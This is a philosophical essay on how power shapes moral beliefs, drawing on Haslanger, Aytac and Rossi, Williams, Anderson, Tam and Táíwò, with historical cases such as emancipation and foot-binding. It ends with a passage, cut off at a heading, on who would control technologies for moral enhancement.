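The consensus calculation gives less reason to doubt norms that spread against the wishes of the powerful. Suppose that powerful people oppose a norm and have an 80% chance of preventing agreement on it, whether or not it is sound. Of 100 sound norms, 18 would still win agreement, as would 2 of 100 unsound ones. Consensus would be rarer, but it would still raise confidence from 50% to 90%. Early agreement among British shopkeepers that slavery was wrong, when rich merchants and planters wanted them to think otherwise, is therefore better evidence than the same agreement a century later, when their grandchildren had learned it at school.

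But people with a powerful opponent can be biased too. Tenants would gain if rent were robbery, so Worsnip's suspicion applies to them as well as to their landlords. The most reliable judges would be people who had heard both sides and had little to gain either way, but such people are hard to find on most questions about equality.

Someone today who has never doubted that slavery is wrong should therefore give little weight to their neighbours' unanimous agreement. Setting that agreement aside hardly weakens the case against slavery, because the reasons against owning people are easy to state without mentioning what anyone else thinks. Fewer people could so easily defend the view that every adult should have exactly one vote, which most of them also learned at school.

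## By what standard can a critic call a norm biased?

Someone who defends one vote per adult will probably appeal to fairness, which most people learn about in the same schools that teach them about voting. Critics of power have the same problem, since their standards also come from the society they are judging. Some philosophers think critics know enough about justice to rely on that knowledge anyway. Others try to do without moral standards and ask only whether people have good grounds for their beliefs.

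### Injustice as the standard

Tommie Shelby and the philosopher Sally Haslanger both think an ideology is faulty when it helps to sustain injustice or oppression. They disagree about what an ideology consists of. Shelby thinks racism, for example, consists of misleading beliefs and implicit attitudes. In *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* (2017), Haslanger argues that it also includes practices, social meanings and material conditions that reinforce one another. On her view, if a landlord stopped believing that tenants are lazy but kept using leases written on that assumption, the ideology would remain.

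On either view, the critic needs to know what is unjust. Haslanger (2021), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, argues that this doesn't require a theory of justice. Even without one, people know that slavery and rape are wrong, and philosophers use such judgments to test their theories. But Haslanger admits that the difficult cases are practices that most people take for granted, such as wage contracts and the division of labour in families. She quotes Adam Smith, who counted something as a necessity if respectable poor people would be ashamed to appear in public without it. In Scotland in his day, men needed leather shoes by this standard, but women did not. A critic who used local ideas of decency to measure poverty would have seen nothing wrong with women going barefoot.

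For cases like this, Haslanger recommends consciousness raising, in which people in a similar position compare their experiences and come to see them differently. It often begins with a "gut refusal" to put up with something. This proves little by itself, since a child who doesn't want to go to bed may feel the same way. The person describes the problem to others in the same position to find out whether it is personal, the fault of one bad individual, or something that regularly happens to people like her. The group then proposes an explanation and tests it against the available evidence, including social science. If the evidence supports the explanation, they can make a moral claim that other people have to take into account, though other claims may outweigh it.

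Haslanger gives the example of the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974. Its members discovered that people had considered all of them ugly because they were smart, and they called this being "smart-ugly". Until they compared experiences, each could have thought the problem was her own appearance.

Haslanger accepts that people who come to see the world in a new way can also be wrong. She mentions neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination, and says that nobody has to honour a demand based on claims that the evidence refutes. This is a good answer to someone who thinks vaccines harm children. But she concedes that some moral disagreements may not depend on facts that anyone can check. Suppose a group of landlords meet, discover that tenants everywhere resent them, and conclude that society treats landlords unjustly. They may be right about the resentment,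 so a critic who rejects their conclusion has to say that the resentment is deserved or that it doesn't amount to oppression, and both are moral judgments.

Aytac and Rossi object that Haslanger takes for granted moral knowledge that ideology may have distorted. They find two sources for this knowledge in her earlier work. People directly affected by a practice are likely to know more of the morally relevant facts, and people living in good enough conditions can know some basic moral truths simply because they are human. Aytac and Rossi reply that oppressed people disagree with one another. Liberal and radical feminists, for instance, each think their side is the truly emancipatory one, so a critic who relies on feminists must still choose between them. Social movements can also reproduce the hierarchies of the society around them. Haslanger's later account partly answers this, because she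 doesn't take the oppressed at their word and stresses that people used to an unjust practice may not see it as unjust.

Aytac and Rossi also argue that if people already know the basic moral truths, critics don't need to make moral claims. A socialist could explain how wage labour works, and workers who already think exploitation is wrong would conclude for themselves that wage labour is wrong. This may be good advice about persuasion, but the argument still depends on a moral belief. Workers who learn how much profit their employer makes from them will see no injustice in it unless they already think such profits can be unfair.

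### Power as a judge in its own case

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test, which he called the critical theory principle, based on how people came to accept a moral claim. *Property, Legitimacy, Ideology* (Rossi and Argenton 2020) quotes the version in his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Suppose a woman learns that she accepts a moral claim *only* because somebody's power made her accept it, and that this person benefits from her acceptance. Williams thought she would then have no reason to go on accepting it. If the claim is meant to justify power, her acceptance doesn't count in its favour when that same power produced her acceptance.

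The word "only" makes this a narrow test. A tenant who feels grateful partly because his landlord once waived a month's rent has another reason for his belief, so the principle doesn't require him to give it up. The villagers who condemn revenge killing solely because the king's priest told them to would have to give up their belief or find a better reason for it.

Williams connected the principle with people's interest in freedom, meaning not being in someone else's power, especially power they don't recognise. Rossi and Argenton object that the desire for freedom may be as much a product of past power as the desire for secure property, and that Williams relied on it without checking where it came from. Sleat (2023) replies in *Against Realist Ideology Critique* that Williams did examine the history of freedom as a political value, in an article from about the same time. Williams was trying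 to show that people could still value freedom once they understood the origins of the idea.

Aytac and Rossi argue, without appealing to freedom, that people reason in a circle when they trust an authority because it told them to. Some circular reasoning is harmless. People can hardly check their eyesight without using their eyes, but they have no particular reason to distrust their eyes. Aytac and Rossi think two conditions make the self-justification of power worse. First, the dominant group used motivated reasoning to produce the belief that justifies its power, because its members wanted to think they deserved their position. Second, the group's power protects the belief from challenge, so mistakes that others would have pointed out survive. Tenants have biases too, but if they could argue with landlords on equal terms, the two groups would be more likely to expose each other's worst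 errors.

Aytac and Rossi look for evidence that a hierarchy explains why a belief is widespread, and that the belief helps to preserve the hierarchy. If they find both, they conclude that nobody should use the belief to justify the hierarchy, and that people have some reason to withdraw support from the hierarchy until somebody offers a better justification. They don't conclude that the hierarchy is wrong, since other reasons may justify it.

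### Fathers and presidents

Aytac and Rossi apply their standard to patriarchy in the Middle East and North Africa, using other scholars' research. Many governments there have educated girls, employed women and given them the vote, while keeping family laws that leave women under the control or protection of male relatives. Rulers also compare themselves to fathers. The political scientist Meral Ugur-Cinar found that President Erdoğan of Turkey presented himself in speeches as the father of the nation, and his opponents as unruly women and youngsters.

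According to Aytac and Rossi, people with power in this case encourage the beliefs that justify it, both in the state and in the family. Rulers keep patriarchal family laws in place, partly by ignoring feminist demands to change them, and then use people's respect for fathers to justify their own authority. In the family, older men raise children to believe that the young should obey older men.

The laws and speeches show that rulers support and use these norms, but not that the norms are widespread because of that support, and Aytac and Rossi acknowledge that the state may not be the only cause. Comparing attitudes before and after a reform of family law would be a better test. The evidence about families is weaker. Egalitarian parents also pass on their values, and one cited study, on how partner violence passes from one generation to the next, comes from Bangladesh. Aytac and Rossi reply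 that very hierarchical families probably demand more obedience than a society needs to function, but they admit they don't know how much it needs.

Their own description also suggests a different reason people accept patriarchal authority. Where jobs are scarce and insecure, families and religious communities look after members who comply. A young man whose uncle can find him work has good reason to be polite to him, whatever anyone taught him as a child. He may still think his uncle has no right to give him orders.

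Aytac and Rossi deliberately chose a case that critics with other approaches would probably judge the same way. This makes it a good illustration of their method but a poor test of whether the method can find bias that other critics would miss.

### Did the state teach people to believe in property?

Private property is a harder case, because many people who distrust the state see property as protection against it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick assumed that people own themselves and can come to own other things, then imagined them living without a government. They would join associations to protect their rights, which would develop into professional agencies. One agency would eventually dominate and become a minimal state, which does little beyond enforcing property rights and contracts. Nozick argued that a state that could arise this way,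 without violating anyone's rights, would be legitimate. He acknowledged that he had no precise theory of where the rights came from, so his argument depends largely on readers finding them obvious.

Rossi and Argenton argue that readers find these rights obvious because of the state. In hunter-gatherer bands, individuals usually owned movable goods, but land belonged to groups of relatives, and nobody could shut a family out of what it needed to live. Later, chiefs took land for their own clans. In a study of seven early civilisations, the archaeologist Bruce Trigger found that private landownership grew as rulers forced farmers to hand over more of their crops. Rulers also rewarded officials with land. James Scott suggests that private landownership suited rulers because a state can collect taxes more easily if it knows who owns each field. The Qin rulers of China surveyed their farmland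 and linked every plot to a taxpayer. Much later, English landowners used their influence over the state to enclose common land, and European colonisers spread individual ownership to much of the rest of the world.

Rossi and Argenton call the connection between the earliest states and English capitalism "somewhat speculative", and they mention that a few foraging societies may have had something like private landownership before there were chiefs. Trigger also found no evidence of privately owned land in most early civilisations, so many early states apparently did not have it. The history is good evidence that states greatly expanded private landownership, but weaker evidence that it could only have come from states.

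The larger gap is between evidence of how land was held and evidence of what people believed about it. A land survey records who paid tax on a field, but not whether the farmer thought he had a natural right to it. People who owned their own tools might have extended the idea of ownership to land without any help from the state. Rossi and Argenton can accept this, because they claim only that the state made people treat property as a nearly absolute limit on politics. The squatters in Buenos Aires who got legal title became more likely to think that a person can succeed alone, which slightly supports that claim. But someone could believe this about success and still think that governments create property rights.

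Rossi and Argenton's further claim, that the idea of owning oneself depends on the kind of property that states created, is less convincing. In the American South, the law made enslaved people the property of their owners. An enslaved woman who believed that her body was her own did so in defiance of the state and of the richest people she knew. They didn't want her to believe it, so their wishes can't explain why the belief appealed to her.

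Rossi and Argenton conclude only that a belief produced by the state can't help to justify the state, which would then be judging its own case. They don't say that private property is unjust or that Nozick's assumptions are false. An economist who defends private property because it makes people richer can ignore the argument, and so can a philosopher with a worked-out theory of natural rights. Nozick could reply that his story was only hypothetical, so real history doesn't matter. Rossi and Argenton answer that Nozick thought the differences between a just imaginary history and the real one were morally important. The story also works only for readers who already share his view of property.

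It is less clear that the state benefits from this view. Nozick used property rights to limit the state and compared taxation to forced labour. A king who registers land to tax it has no obvious interest in teaching his subjects to see taxes that way. Large landowners benefit much more from that belief. So the argument works better against landowners who enclosed the commons and then spoke of a natural right to property than against the state in general. To complete it, Rossi and Argenton would need more evidence about who spread the belief and how.

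Rossi and Argenton's rule would also affect people who disagree with Nozick. A democrat who wants to show that the state is legitimate couldn't just say that equal votes are obviously fair, because state schools teach this too. Rossi and Argenton allow people to rely on beliefs the state has influenced when discussing subjects other than its legitimacy. It seems reasonable to ask both libertarians and democrats for a better reason than obviousness. Democrats have several, including that governments tend to neglect people who can't vote them out.

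Another libertarian, Michael Huemer, trusts common-sense morality but distrusts common-sense beliefs about political authority, because people tend to obey and governments influence how they think. Rossi and Argenton agree with him about authority, but reply that power has also shaped many moral beliefs that seem to have nothing to do with politics, possibly including his beliefs about property.

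### Sleat's objections

Sleat argues that if a group benefits from a belief, that is a reason to suspect the belief, but not to reject it. People can reason well even when they have something to gain. Ruling groups always benefit from beliefs that justify their rule, so if benefiting were enough to discredit a belief, no hierarchy could have a sound justification.

Aytac and Rossi don't think it is enough to show that a belief serves a powerful group's interests. They also want evidence that power spread the belief and protected it. But they rely on the group's position and general findings in psychology to infer that its reasoning was motivated. The Swedish lottery winners' views followed their interests on some questions but not on others, which suggests that this inference is risky. A critic therefore needs some evidence about the particular belief.

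Sleat adds that accusing people of motivated reasoning normally implies that they are wrong. When parents refuse to believe that their child takes drugs, others call it self-deception because the evidence shows that the child does. It is much harder to say what evidence a president has ignored when he calls protesters unruly women, because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a mistake in moral reasoning. Aytac and Rossi wanted to avoid judging whether such beliefs are true, but Sleat thinks they can't.

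People also disagree about who the dominant group is. Sleat notes that some white men feel oppressed by progressive campaigners, who see white men as the oppressors. The dominant group is easy to identify in a district where a few families own all the land, but harder to identify in a country where one group runs the universities and another runs the banks. There, each group can accuse the other of spreading self-serving beliefs, and both may be partly right.

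Sleat also doubts that political criticism can do without morality. People should examine moral concepts that power has influenced, but may find that some are still worth keeping. Standards of knowledge are political too, as American disputes over where Barack Obama was born and who won the 2020 election showed. Critics also have to explain why it matters whether people's beliefs about their rulers are well founded, since a person who cares more about peace might prefer a comforting myth. Sleat thinks that wanting to do without such myths is itself an ethical position.

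Aytac and Rossi had already argued that standards of knowledge only need to be less distorted than moral ones. Rulers depend more directly on what people think about duty and obedience than on what they think about evidence. This is a plausible reason to think standards of knowledge are safer to use, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer a well-founded belief to a useful one.

### Rossi's reply

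In *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, Rossi (2025) answers Sleat with reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Nobody should trust a broken thermometer, even when it happens to be right. Similarly, a critic with good evidence that a belief came from an unreliable process can call it unjustified without showing that it is false. Rossi adds that people also need evidence for their beliefs, and that subordinate groups often lack it because the powerful have suppressed debate.

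This is a good answer to the claim that critics must first prove a belief false. It resembles Vavova's advice to lower one's confidence in response to independent evidence of error. But critics still have to show that the process was unreliable, which they can check when the beliefs are factual. If landlords have often predicted that lower rents would ruin the district, and it has never happened, their next prediction deserves little trust. Nobody can count how often landlords have been right about *morality* without first deciding which moral beliefs are true.

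Critics can sometimes show that a belief is biased without knowing the right answer, by showing that the process that produced it did not depend on the belief's merits. A coin toss is a bad way to decide whether tenants owe their landlord gratitude, whatever the right answer is. So is relying on a landlord's school that would have taught gratitude whether or not tenants owed it. But to show that tenants owe no gratitude, a critic would still need a moral argument, perhaps that people don't owe gratitude for something they have paid for.

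The philosopher Rebecca Clark also raised the problem that people may have a second, good reason for a belief that power also led them to hold. Rossi replies that he is interested in why a belief is widespread. A few philosophers may have excellent arguments for private property, but if hardly anyone else has heard them, those arguments don't explain why most people believe in it. This is a fair point about public opinion, but it gives the philosophers no reason to change their minds.

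Rossi accepts that his approach counts against most hierarchies and says that Sleat's discomfort with this is political. This answer is incomplete, because a standard also has to distinguish between hierarchies. An elected government that pays for schools but leaves newspapers free to attack it is very different from a father who punishes questions. Aytac and Rossi can draw this distinction, since they treat the risk of distortion as a matter of degree and consider a belief more suspect when it is protected from challenge.

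Rossi suggests identifying who is dominant in a society by tracing who popularised its common justifications. The ideal of the male breadwinner may survive even where few families can live on one wage and no powerful group still promotes it. By contrast, the idea that workers should treat themselves as small businesses spread widely from a small network of economists and think tanks. Rossi presents this as a research programme and admits that it is unclear how to combine findings about many separate beliefs to show who holds power. Critics would also be arguing in a circle if they identified the powerful by their success in spreading beliefs and then used that power to explain the same success, so they need separate evidence of power, such as who appoints the teachers or owns the newspapers.

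Rossi wants people to check their moral beliefs for the influence of power before relying on them, but he denies that he wants to remove morality from politics. He also thinks that, other things being equal, the people subject to power are the best judges of it because they know its effects, although subordination can distort their views too. Haslanger's position is similar, and her method of comparing experiences and testing explanations is one way to do the checking Rossi recommends. They still disagree about whether critics should begin by judging something unjust.

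Even the rule that Aytac and Rossi rely on has a suspicious origin. They open their paper with a line from *The Federalist*, "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". Its author, James Madison, owned slaves, and in the same essay he worried that majorities would demand the abolition of debts and an equal division of property. But people can test the rule in cases where Madison's class had nothing at stake, and it held up in the mock lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and the study of Princeton and Dartmouth football fans. A tenant can learn the rule from a football match and then use it to question what his landlord's school taught him about rent.

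## What has corrected moral views that power had biased?

A tenant who has learned to distrust anyone judging a dispute in which they have a stake still doesn't know what he owes his landlord, and the landlord may never have learned the same lesson. Philosophers disagree about what would help them, partly because they disagree about whether the bias lies in how people reason, what they know, or what they expect of one another.

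### Making principles and judgments fit

Moral philosophers usually try to improve their views by reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases to fit each other. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises whichever seems less secure. Suppose a landlord believes that people deserve only what they have worked for, and also that he deserves the rents he inherited. He could give up his claim to the rents, or he could amend the principle so that people also deserve what their parents worked for. Either change would remove the conflict. He will probably amend the principle, because his right to the rents seems more secure to him when everyone he socializes with finds it obvious.

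Rawls tried to keep self-interest out of moral reasoning by setting aside judgments that people make when they are upset or stand to gain. This rules out a landlord's opinion of his own rents, but not the same opinion held by a schoolmaster who collects no rent and learned it from his textbooks. If everyone in a discussion shares a bias, their judgments may still fit together very well. Many philosophers therefore prefer a wider version of Rawls's method, in which people also consider rival moral theories and evidence from the social sciences. This helps only if someone has been able to develop the rival theories and get them heard.

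Anderson doubts that philosophers can correct these biases alone. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she points out that they are few and unrepresentative, so they can't easily know what other people could accept. She also distrusts judgments about imagined cases. People who think hard about a real decision often regret it once they see the results, and she expects them to do even worse with situations they will never face.

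### Claims that the powerful cannot ignore

One remedy Anderson proposes is contentious politics, in which people protest, strike, boycott or disobey until those who enforce a norm have to answer them. She thinks powerful people seldom reason seriously about complaints they can safely ignore. Her example in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview is the American civil rights movement. Southern defenders of segregation were willing to discuss it indefinitely as long as nothing changed. Then protesters disrupted business, television showed the system's violence, and Northern companies, hurt by the publicity, pressed their Southern department stores to desegregate.

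Contention corrects a bias only if people also learn something from it. A shop owner who desegregates to protect his sales may have learned nothing about justice. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam describes what Anderson thinks white Americans and Europeans learned from contention over slavery. Slaves who freed themselves and fought in wars gave evidence against the claim that they were unfit for freedom. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, many of whom thought of slavery mainly as cruelty and offered pity and protection. Black abolitionists demanded full legal and political rights, which even the kindest master would have denied his slaves.

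There is some statistical evidence that protest changes beliefs. The political scientist Soumyajit Mazumder reported in 2018 that white people in counties that had civil rights protests in the 1960s were later less racially resentful, and more supportive of affirmative action, than those in comparable counties without protests. But activists may have chosen places where white opinion was already softening, and statistical adjustments can't fully rule this out.

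Contention also works for people who are wrong. White Southerners organised boycotts and marches to keep Black children out of their schools. Good arguments are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones, but a blocked road puts the same pressure on people whatever the protesters want. Protest can also make motivated reasoning worse. In *Can We Talk?*, Anderson observes that people who hear another group's concerns as an attack on their own group's standing resist the facts to avoid shame and blame.

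### Trying freedom out

Anderson's other remedy, which she takes from the American philosopher John Dewey, is experiments in living. People adopt a new norm and find out whether they can accept the results. These experiments can correct a bias because people sometimes see predictions fail. Condorcet, for example, imagined that slaves would form mobs and take revenge if their owners freed them all at once.

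Britain tested predictions like this on a large scale. According to Gabriel, Colonial Secretary Edward Stanley called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he proposed it to Parliament in 1833, and the law took effect the following year, covering 800,000 people. Most colonies began with a period of compulsory "apprenticeship", but Antigua freed its slaves immediately. No massacre followed, and the island's sugar production held up.

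In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson examines what people thought such experiments were testing. Many British politicians wanted to know whether free workers would produce as much sugar as slaves had. Freed people had a different question, which was how far they could live without a master. The two sides fought over the terms of work in every society that abolished slavery:

| Place | What governments or planters tried to impose | What freed people did | What emerged |
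|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Compulsory plantation work under military supervision, for a share of the crop | Left for small plots and evaded the labour laws | Mostly small farms |
| Jamaica | Up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week until 1838, then low wages and high rents | Withdrew their labour and bought or occupied land | Smallholdings, often combined with some estate work |
| Southern United States | Year-long contracts for work in supervised gangs, with penalties for leaving | Refused gang labour, and many women left the fields | Sharecropping by families, often in debt |

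Anderson concludes that freed people in all three places won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for on moral grounds. Their participation also partly corrected racist ideas about them. Both of her remedies applied in these cases, since planters needed labour and could not ignore workers who withheld it. It is therefore hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

People disagreed about whether West Indian emancipation had succeeded. Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved within about a decade, and Haiti's sugar exports almost disappeared. Christy called emancipation a "commercial failure" in *A Lecture on the Present Relations of Free Labor to Slave Labor*, an 1850 lecture for Ohio's constitutional convention. He worked for the American Colonization Society, which wanted to send free Black Americans to Africa. In 1849, the writer Thomas Carlyle had argued that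 the authorities should force Black West Indians to work.

British abolitionists had their own reasons to misread the results. Most had expected freed people to stay on the plantations and become a hard-working, God-fearing peasantry. When this didn't happen, they blamed planters and governments because they were unwilling to admit that their expectations had been unrealistic, according to the history website History in Focus. The planters did deserve some blame. Griffith-Hughes (2003) argues that Jamaican planters responded to apprenticeship with coercion, which drove workers off the estates.

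Freed people could have given a simpler explanation for what white observers called laziness. In Anderson's account, as Tam summarises it, they were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. The same observers admired white men who were their own bosses. The economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later estimated that hours of work per head among Black people in the rural South fell by 28–37% after emancipation. Hours would fall if children, old people and new mothers no longer had to work in the fields, though a planter could see the drop as proof that his former slaves were idle.

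If slaveholders' allies decide what counts as success, an experiment in living can confirm their prejudices. Anderson therefore thinks everyone affected should help design the experiment and interpret its results. Even without everyone's involvement, emancipation was a fairly good test of the prediction that freed slaves would slaughter their masters. It was a much worse test of whether freedom was worth a fall in sugar production, because people had to decide that for themselves.

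### Norms that people hold in common

Tam thinks Anderson misunderstands why Britain tolerated the slave trade for so long. Like the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, she thinks many Britons already knew it was wrong. Even its defenders preferred to talk about economics. But Britons took pride in a nation that protected property and trade, and they felt they owed it to one another to support what made the nation great. Tam borrows the idea of joint commitment from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. When members of a group have shown they are ready to follow a norm together, each expects the others to follow it and feels bound to do the same, so someone can change her mind about the norm and still follow it.

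Some restaurant owners in the segregated South had no moral commitment to segregation and lost money by refusing Black customers, but they refused them anyway because they feared that other white people would think them disloyal. Some of these owners later lobbied for the law that made them serve everyone. An argument that segregation was unjust would not have helped them much, because they needed their competitors to start serving Black customers at the same time.

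Tam's remedy is to show members of a group that a practice goes against what the group stands for. British abolitionists wrote as Britons to other Britons, called the slave trade a national sin, and portrayed planters as un-British "colonials". A 1772 court ruling also helped them. Lord Mansfield ruled that a master could not force a slave to leave England, and much of the public took this to mean that slavery was foreign to English law.

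The end of foot-binding in China is a clearer case. Tam notes that many parents knew the practice was cruel and bound their daughters' feet anyway. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter without a husband. Reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. These pledges let parents act on a moral view that many already held. The political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures from one rural district south of Beijing, where the practice fell from 94% in 1899 to practically zero in 1919.

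Tam's account of Britain is harder to confirm, since nobody surveyed Britons about their private opinions in 1780. She also separates the influence of power from that of shared norms, but merchants and planters may have helped make property and trade part of national honour in the first place. Appeals to honour can also serve bad causes. European governments later used their opposition to slavery to justify conquering much of Africa. Tam accepts that if every member of a group is blind to an injustice, the group also needs to hear from the people it harms.

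### How much argument can do

Moral reasoning is often slow, partly unconscious, and spread over many conversations. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, think critics underestimate argument because they picture someone reading a proof and immediately changing sides. Kumar and May give the example of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation known for picketing soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. She left in 2012 after long exchanges with people on Twitter who were kind to her and pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs.

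In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned some university students to study an argument for vegetarianism and others to study one about charity, then tracked what they bought in campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The students also joined a discussion and could watch a film, so the written argument may not explain the whole drop. Still, the first group acted against a small interest of their own, though a slaveholder had a much larger one to overcome.

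Kumar and May emphasize consistency reasoning, in which people treat like cases alike. A straight man who learns that an old friend is gay may decide that nothing is wrong with his friend, and so probably nothing is wrong with gay strangers either. They think this helped to change attitudes in the United States, where measured bias against gay people fell by a third in about a decade. It probably helped that gay people are born into powerful families as well as poor ones. Landlords are less likely to learn that a close relative is a tenant, so this kind of reasoning may do less to correct their views about tenants.

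Kumar and May also count learning from other people's behaviour as a kind of reasoning. This can spread a new norm quickly, but it is a poor defence against power, because a landlord who controls the schools can produce the behaviour that others learn from. They admit that interests can bias every form of reasoning they discuss, and they recommend talking to people with different experiences with trust and respect. That is difficult for a tenant whose landlord can evict him, and he may need a tenants' union first.

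Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. They mainly criticize a theory that Kumar developed with the philosopher Richmond Campbell. Part of the evidence for that theory comes from experiments in which people judge whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Reading one version of the dilemma first changes the average judgment of another version by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Kumar and Campbell attribute this change to consistency reasoning, but other explanations are possible, and the change is tiny compared with coming to believe that slavery is wrong. Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden found no research that could establish either.

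Historical evidence doesn't establish that better information led people to reason their way to better morals. To show this, a historian would need evidence that the same individuals first acquired the information and then changed their moral views. A third factor, such as rising prosperity, might have caused both. In the case of gay rights, straight people may have become more tolerant first, which made their gay friends more willing to come out. Rehren and Blunden also cite research on contact between groups in which reduced anxiety and greater empathy seemed to matter more than knowledge.

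This is a good reason to distrust confident histories of moral progress, including Tam's, which Rehren and Blunden criticise on the same grounds. Anderson's explanations are also hard to test. But Rehren and Blunden deliberately leave out indirect effects. A few people might reason their way to a new view that then spreads through laws, prestige or conformity. The British antislavery movement could fit this pattern, because a few Quakers and other campaigners reached their conclusions long before most of the people who signed the petitions.

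### Correcting false beliefs

Sometimes people's moral principles are fine but their facts are wrong. A white Southerner who believed that Black men were dangerous might have joined a lynch mob out of a sincere wish to protect his family. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that philosophers concentrate too much on finding sound principles, since false factual beliefs can lead people with decent motives to do terrible things. People have to rely on others for most of what they know, so those others can exploit their consciences by misleading them.

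In an earlier article, *Social Moral Epistemology* (2002), Buchanan proposed comparing institutions by how well they prevent and correct harmful false beliefs. One could compare, for example, whether outsiders can challenge a society's experts and whether experts lose their standing when they are wrong. The slave states, where courts ignored Black witnesses and a doctor could call escaping slavery a disease, did badly on both counts. This standard is useful because people can apply it before they agree about justice. For example, a landlord and a tenant might both accept that a court should hear both of them.

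But open institutions have a mixed record. The Northern states had a much freer press than the South, but racist beliefs were common there too. *Knowing what justice means and being committed to it* raises a doubt about Buchanan's distinction between principles and facts, because someone who is blind to the injustice around him may not firmly grasp justice or be sincerely committed to it. Slaveholders who lost one factual argument often found another. Correcting the facts is therefore more likely to persuade people who had little to gain from the mistake.

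### Movements have elites too

Haslanger and Anderson both argue that social movements play an important part in exposing bias, but the leaders of movements also have interests of their own. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues that the better-off members of a group tend to take control of resources and institutions meant for everyone in it. Scholars of foreign aid had used the term "elite capture" for local notables who diverted money intended for the poor, and Táíwò applies it to political ideas and movements as well. This can happen without a conspiracy, because people with more money, education and free time are more likely to attend meetings.

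Táíwò therefore criticises the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to an oppressed group. A Black professor at a university seminar may know little about life in prison, and the prisoners are not there to correct her. Nor does suffering reliably make people wise, since "oppression is not a prep school". He prefers movements that build institutions and solve practical problems. In Flint, Michigan, for example, officials changed the city's water source in 2014 and insisted that the water was safe. Residents worked with outside scientists to show that it contained dangerous amounts of lead. Other people could test the water, so the residents did not have to rely on deference.

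British antislavery had a version of this problem. Olaudah Equiano and other former slaves campaigned in Britain, but they were a small minority, which may help to explain why the movement's leaders so badly misjudged what freed people would want. An essay for The Open University goes too far when it calls the movement "abolitionism from above" and says that former slaves' experiences did not motivate it.

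Haiti is a harder case, because former slaves led the revolution. Toussaint Louverture, who had been a slave before he became the colony's ruler, needed export crops to pay for his army. He ordered field workers back to the plantations, many of which his officers now ran. The new elite did not restore slavery, but it defined freedom in a way that suited plantation owners.

Elite capture also makes protest weaker evidence that a norm is unjust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people protest against 60% of unjust norms and 20% of just ones. Someone who was 50% confident that a norm is unjust should become 75% confident after seeing a mass protest. But if there is a 50% chance that organisers with something to gain would have produced a protest anyway, people would protest against 80% of unjust norms and 60% of just ones, and that person's confidence should rise only to 57%.

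Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging a moral change by the process that produced it, to avoid assuming that the new view is better. She compares this to drug trials, where a method that reduces bias makes a result more trustworthy but does not guarantee that it is true. This approach is better than counting only the movements one admires. For example, Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, treats progressive movements as sources of moral inquiry, but calling a movement progressive already implies that it was right. Movements can also be reactionary, as the University of Bath notes in its summary of Anderson's lecture.

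A process is more likely to have corrected a bias if the people who lose by the change could object, and if their objections could have altered the result. Suppose a tenants' union takes control of the district's school. The union is probably learning something if it lets landlords explain what drainage costs and changes its demands when their figures turn out to be accurate. Even if the union is right about rent, it has copied the landlord's method if it dismisses any teacher who defends rent.

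Another test is whether a movement applies its principles when they are inconvenient for its own leaders. In the 1890s, some American suffragists told Southern politicians that votes for white women would help secure white supremacy. They were right that women should vote, but they argued for it by appealing to white people's power over Black people. Consistency reasoning helps here because Black women could ask why the argument for self-government didn't apply to them.

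Neither test is conclusive. A fair process can reach the wrong answer, and slaves had no duty to wait until their owners had made all their objections. Neither set of rulers ever listened much to Haiti's field workers. The workers kept leaving the plantations for land of their own, and in 1826 the government passed another law to make them stay but largely failed to enforce it.

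## Would whoever controls a technology for shaping values use it to preserve the existing order?

Rulers have long had schools and official churches, but parents and neighbours have often taught people something else. A drug or genetic change that altered people's values directly would be harder to contradict over dinner. The controller argument is a pessimistic prediction about who would use such a technology, and how:

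1. States, firms or other groups that are already powerful will run any effective value-shaping technology.
2. These groups have an interest in keeping their position.
3. Even controllers who mean well take their idea of good values from a morality that people in their position helped to shape.
4. People whose values the controllers have shaped will be less able to object.
5. The controllers will therefore probably use the technology in ways that protect the existing distribution of power.

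Selfish controllers and well-meaning ones reach the same result by different routes, so the argument doesn't require anybody to be wicked.

Most philosophers who discuss this question write about moral enhancement, which means deliberately improving people's moral motives or judgement, usually by biomedical means. Its best-known advocates, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argue that humanity may destroy itself with modern weapons or climate change because people care too little about strangers and the distant future. They want scientists to find ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

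The argument that whoever controls a technology for shaping values would use it to preserve the existing order is mostly about technologies that don't exist yet, because nothing available now shapes values reliably. De Melo-Martín (2018), in *The Trouble With Moral Enhancement*, calls the conceptual and evidential grounds for moral enhancement precarious. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, remarks that if a drug counts as a moral enhancer whenever it makes people behave better, then alcohol and ecstasy sometimes count too.

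### Who would be in charge

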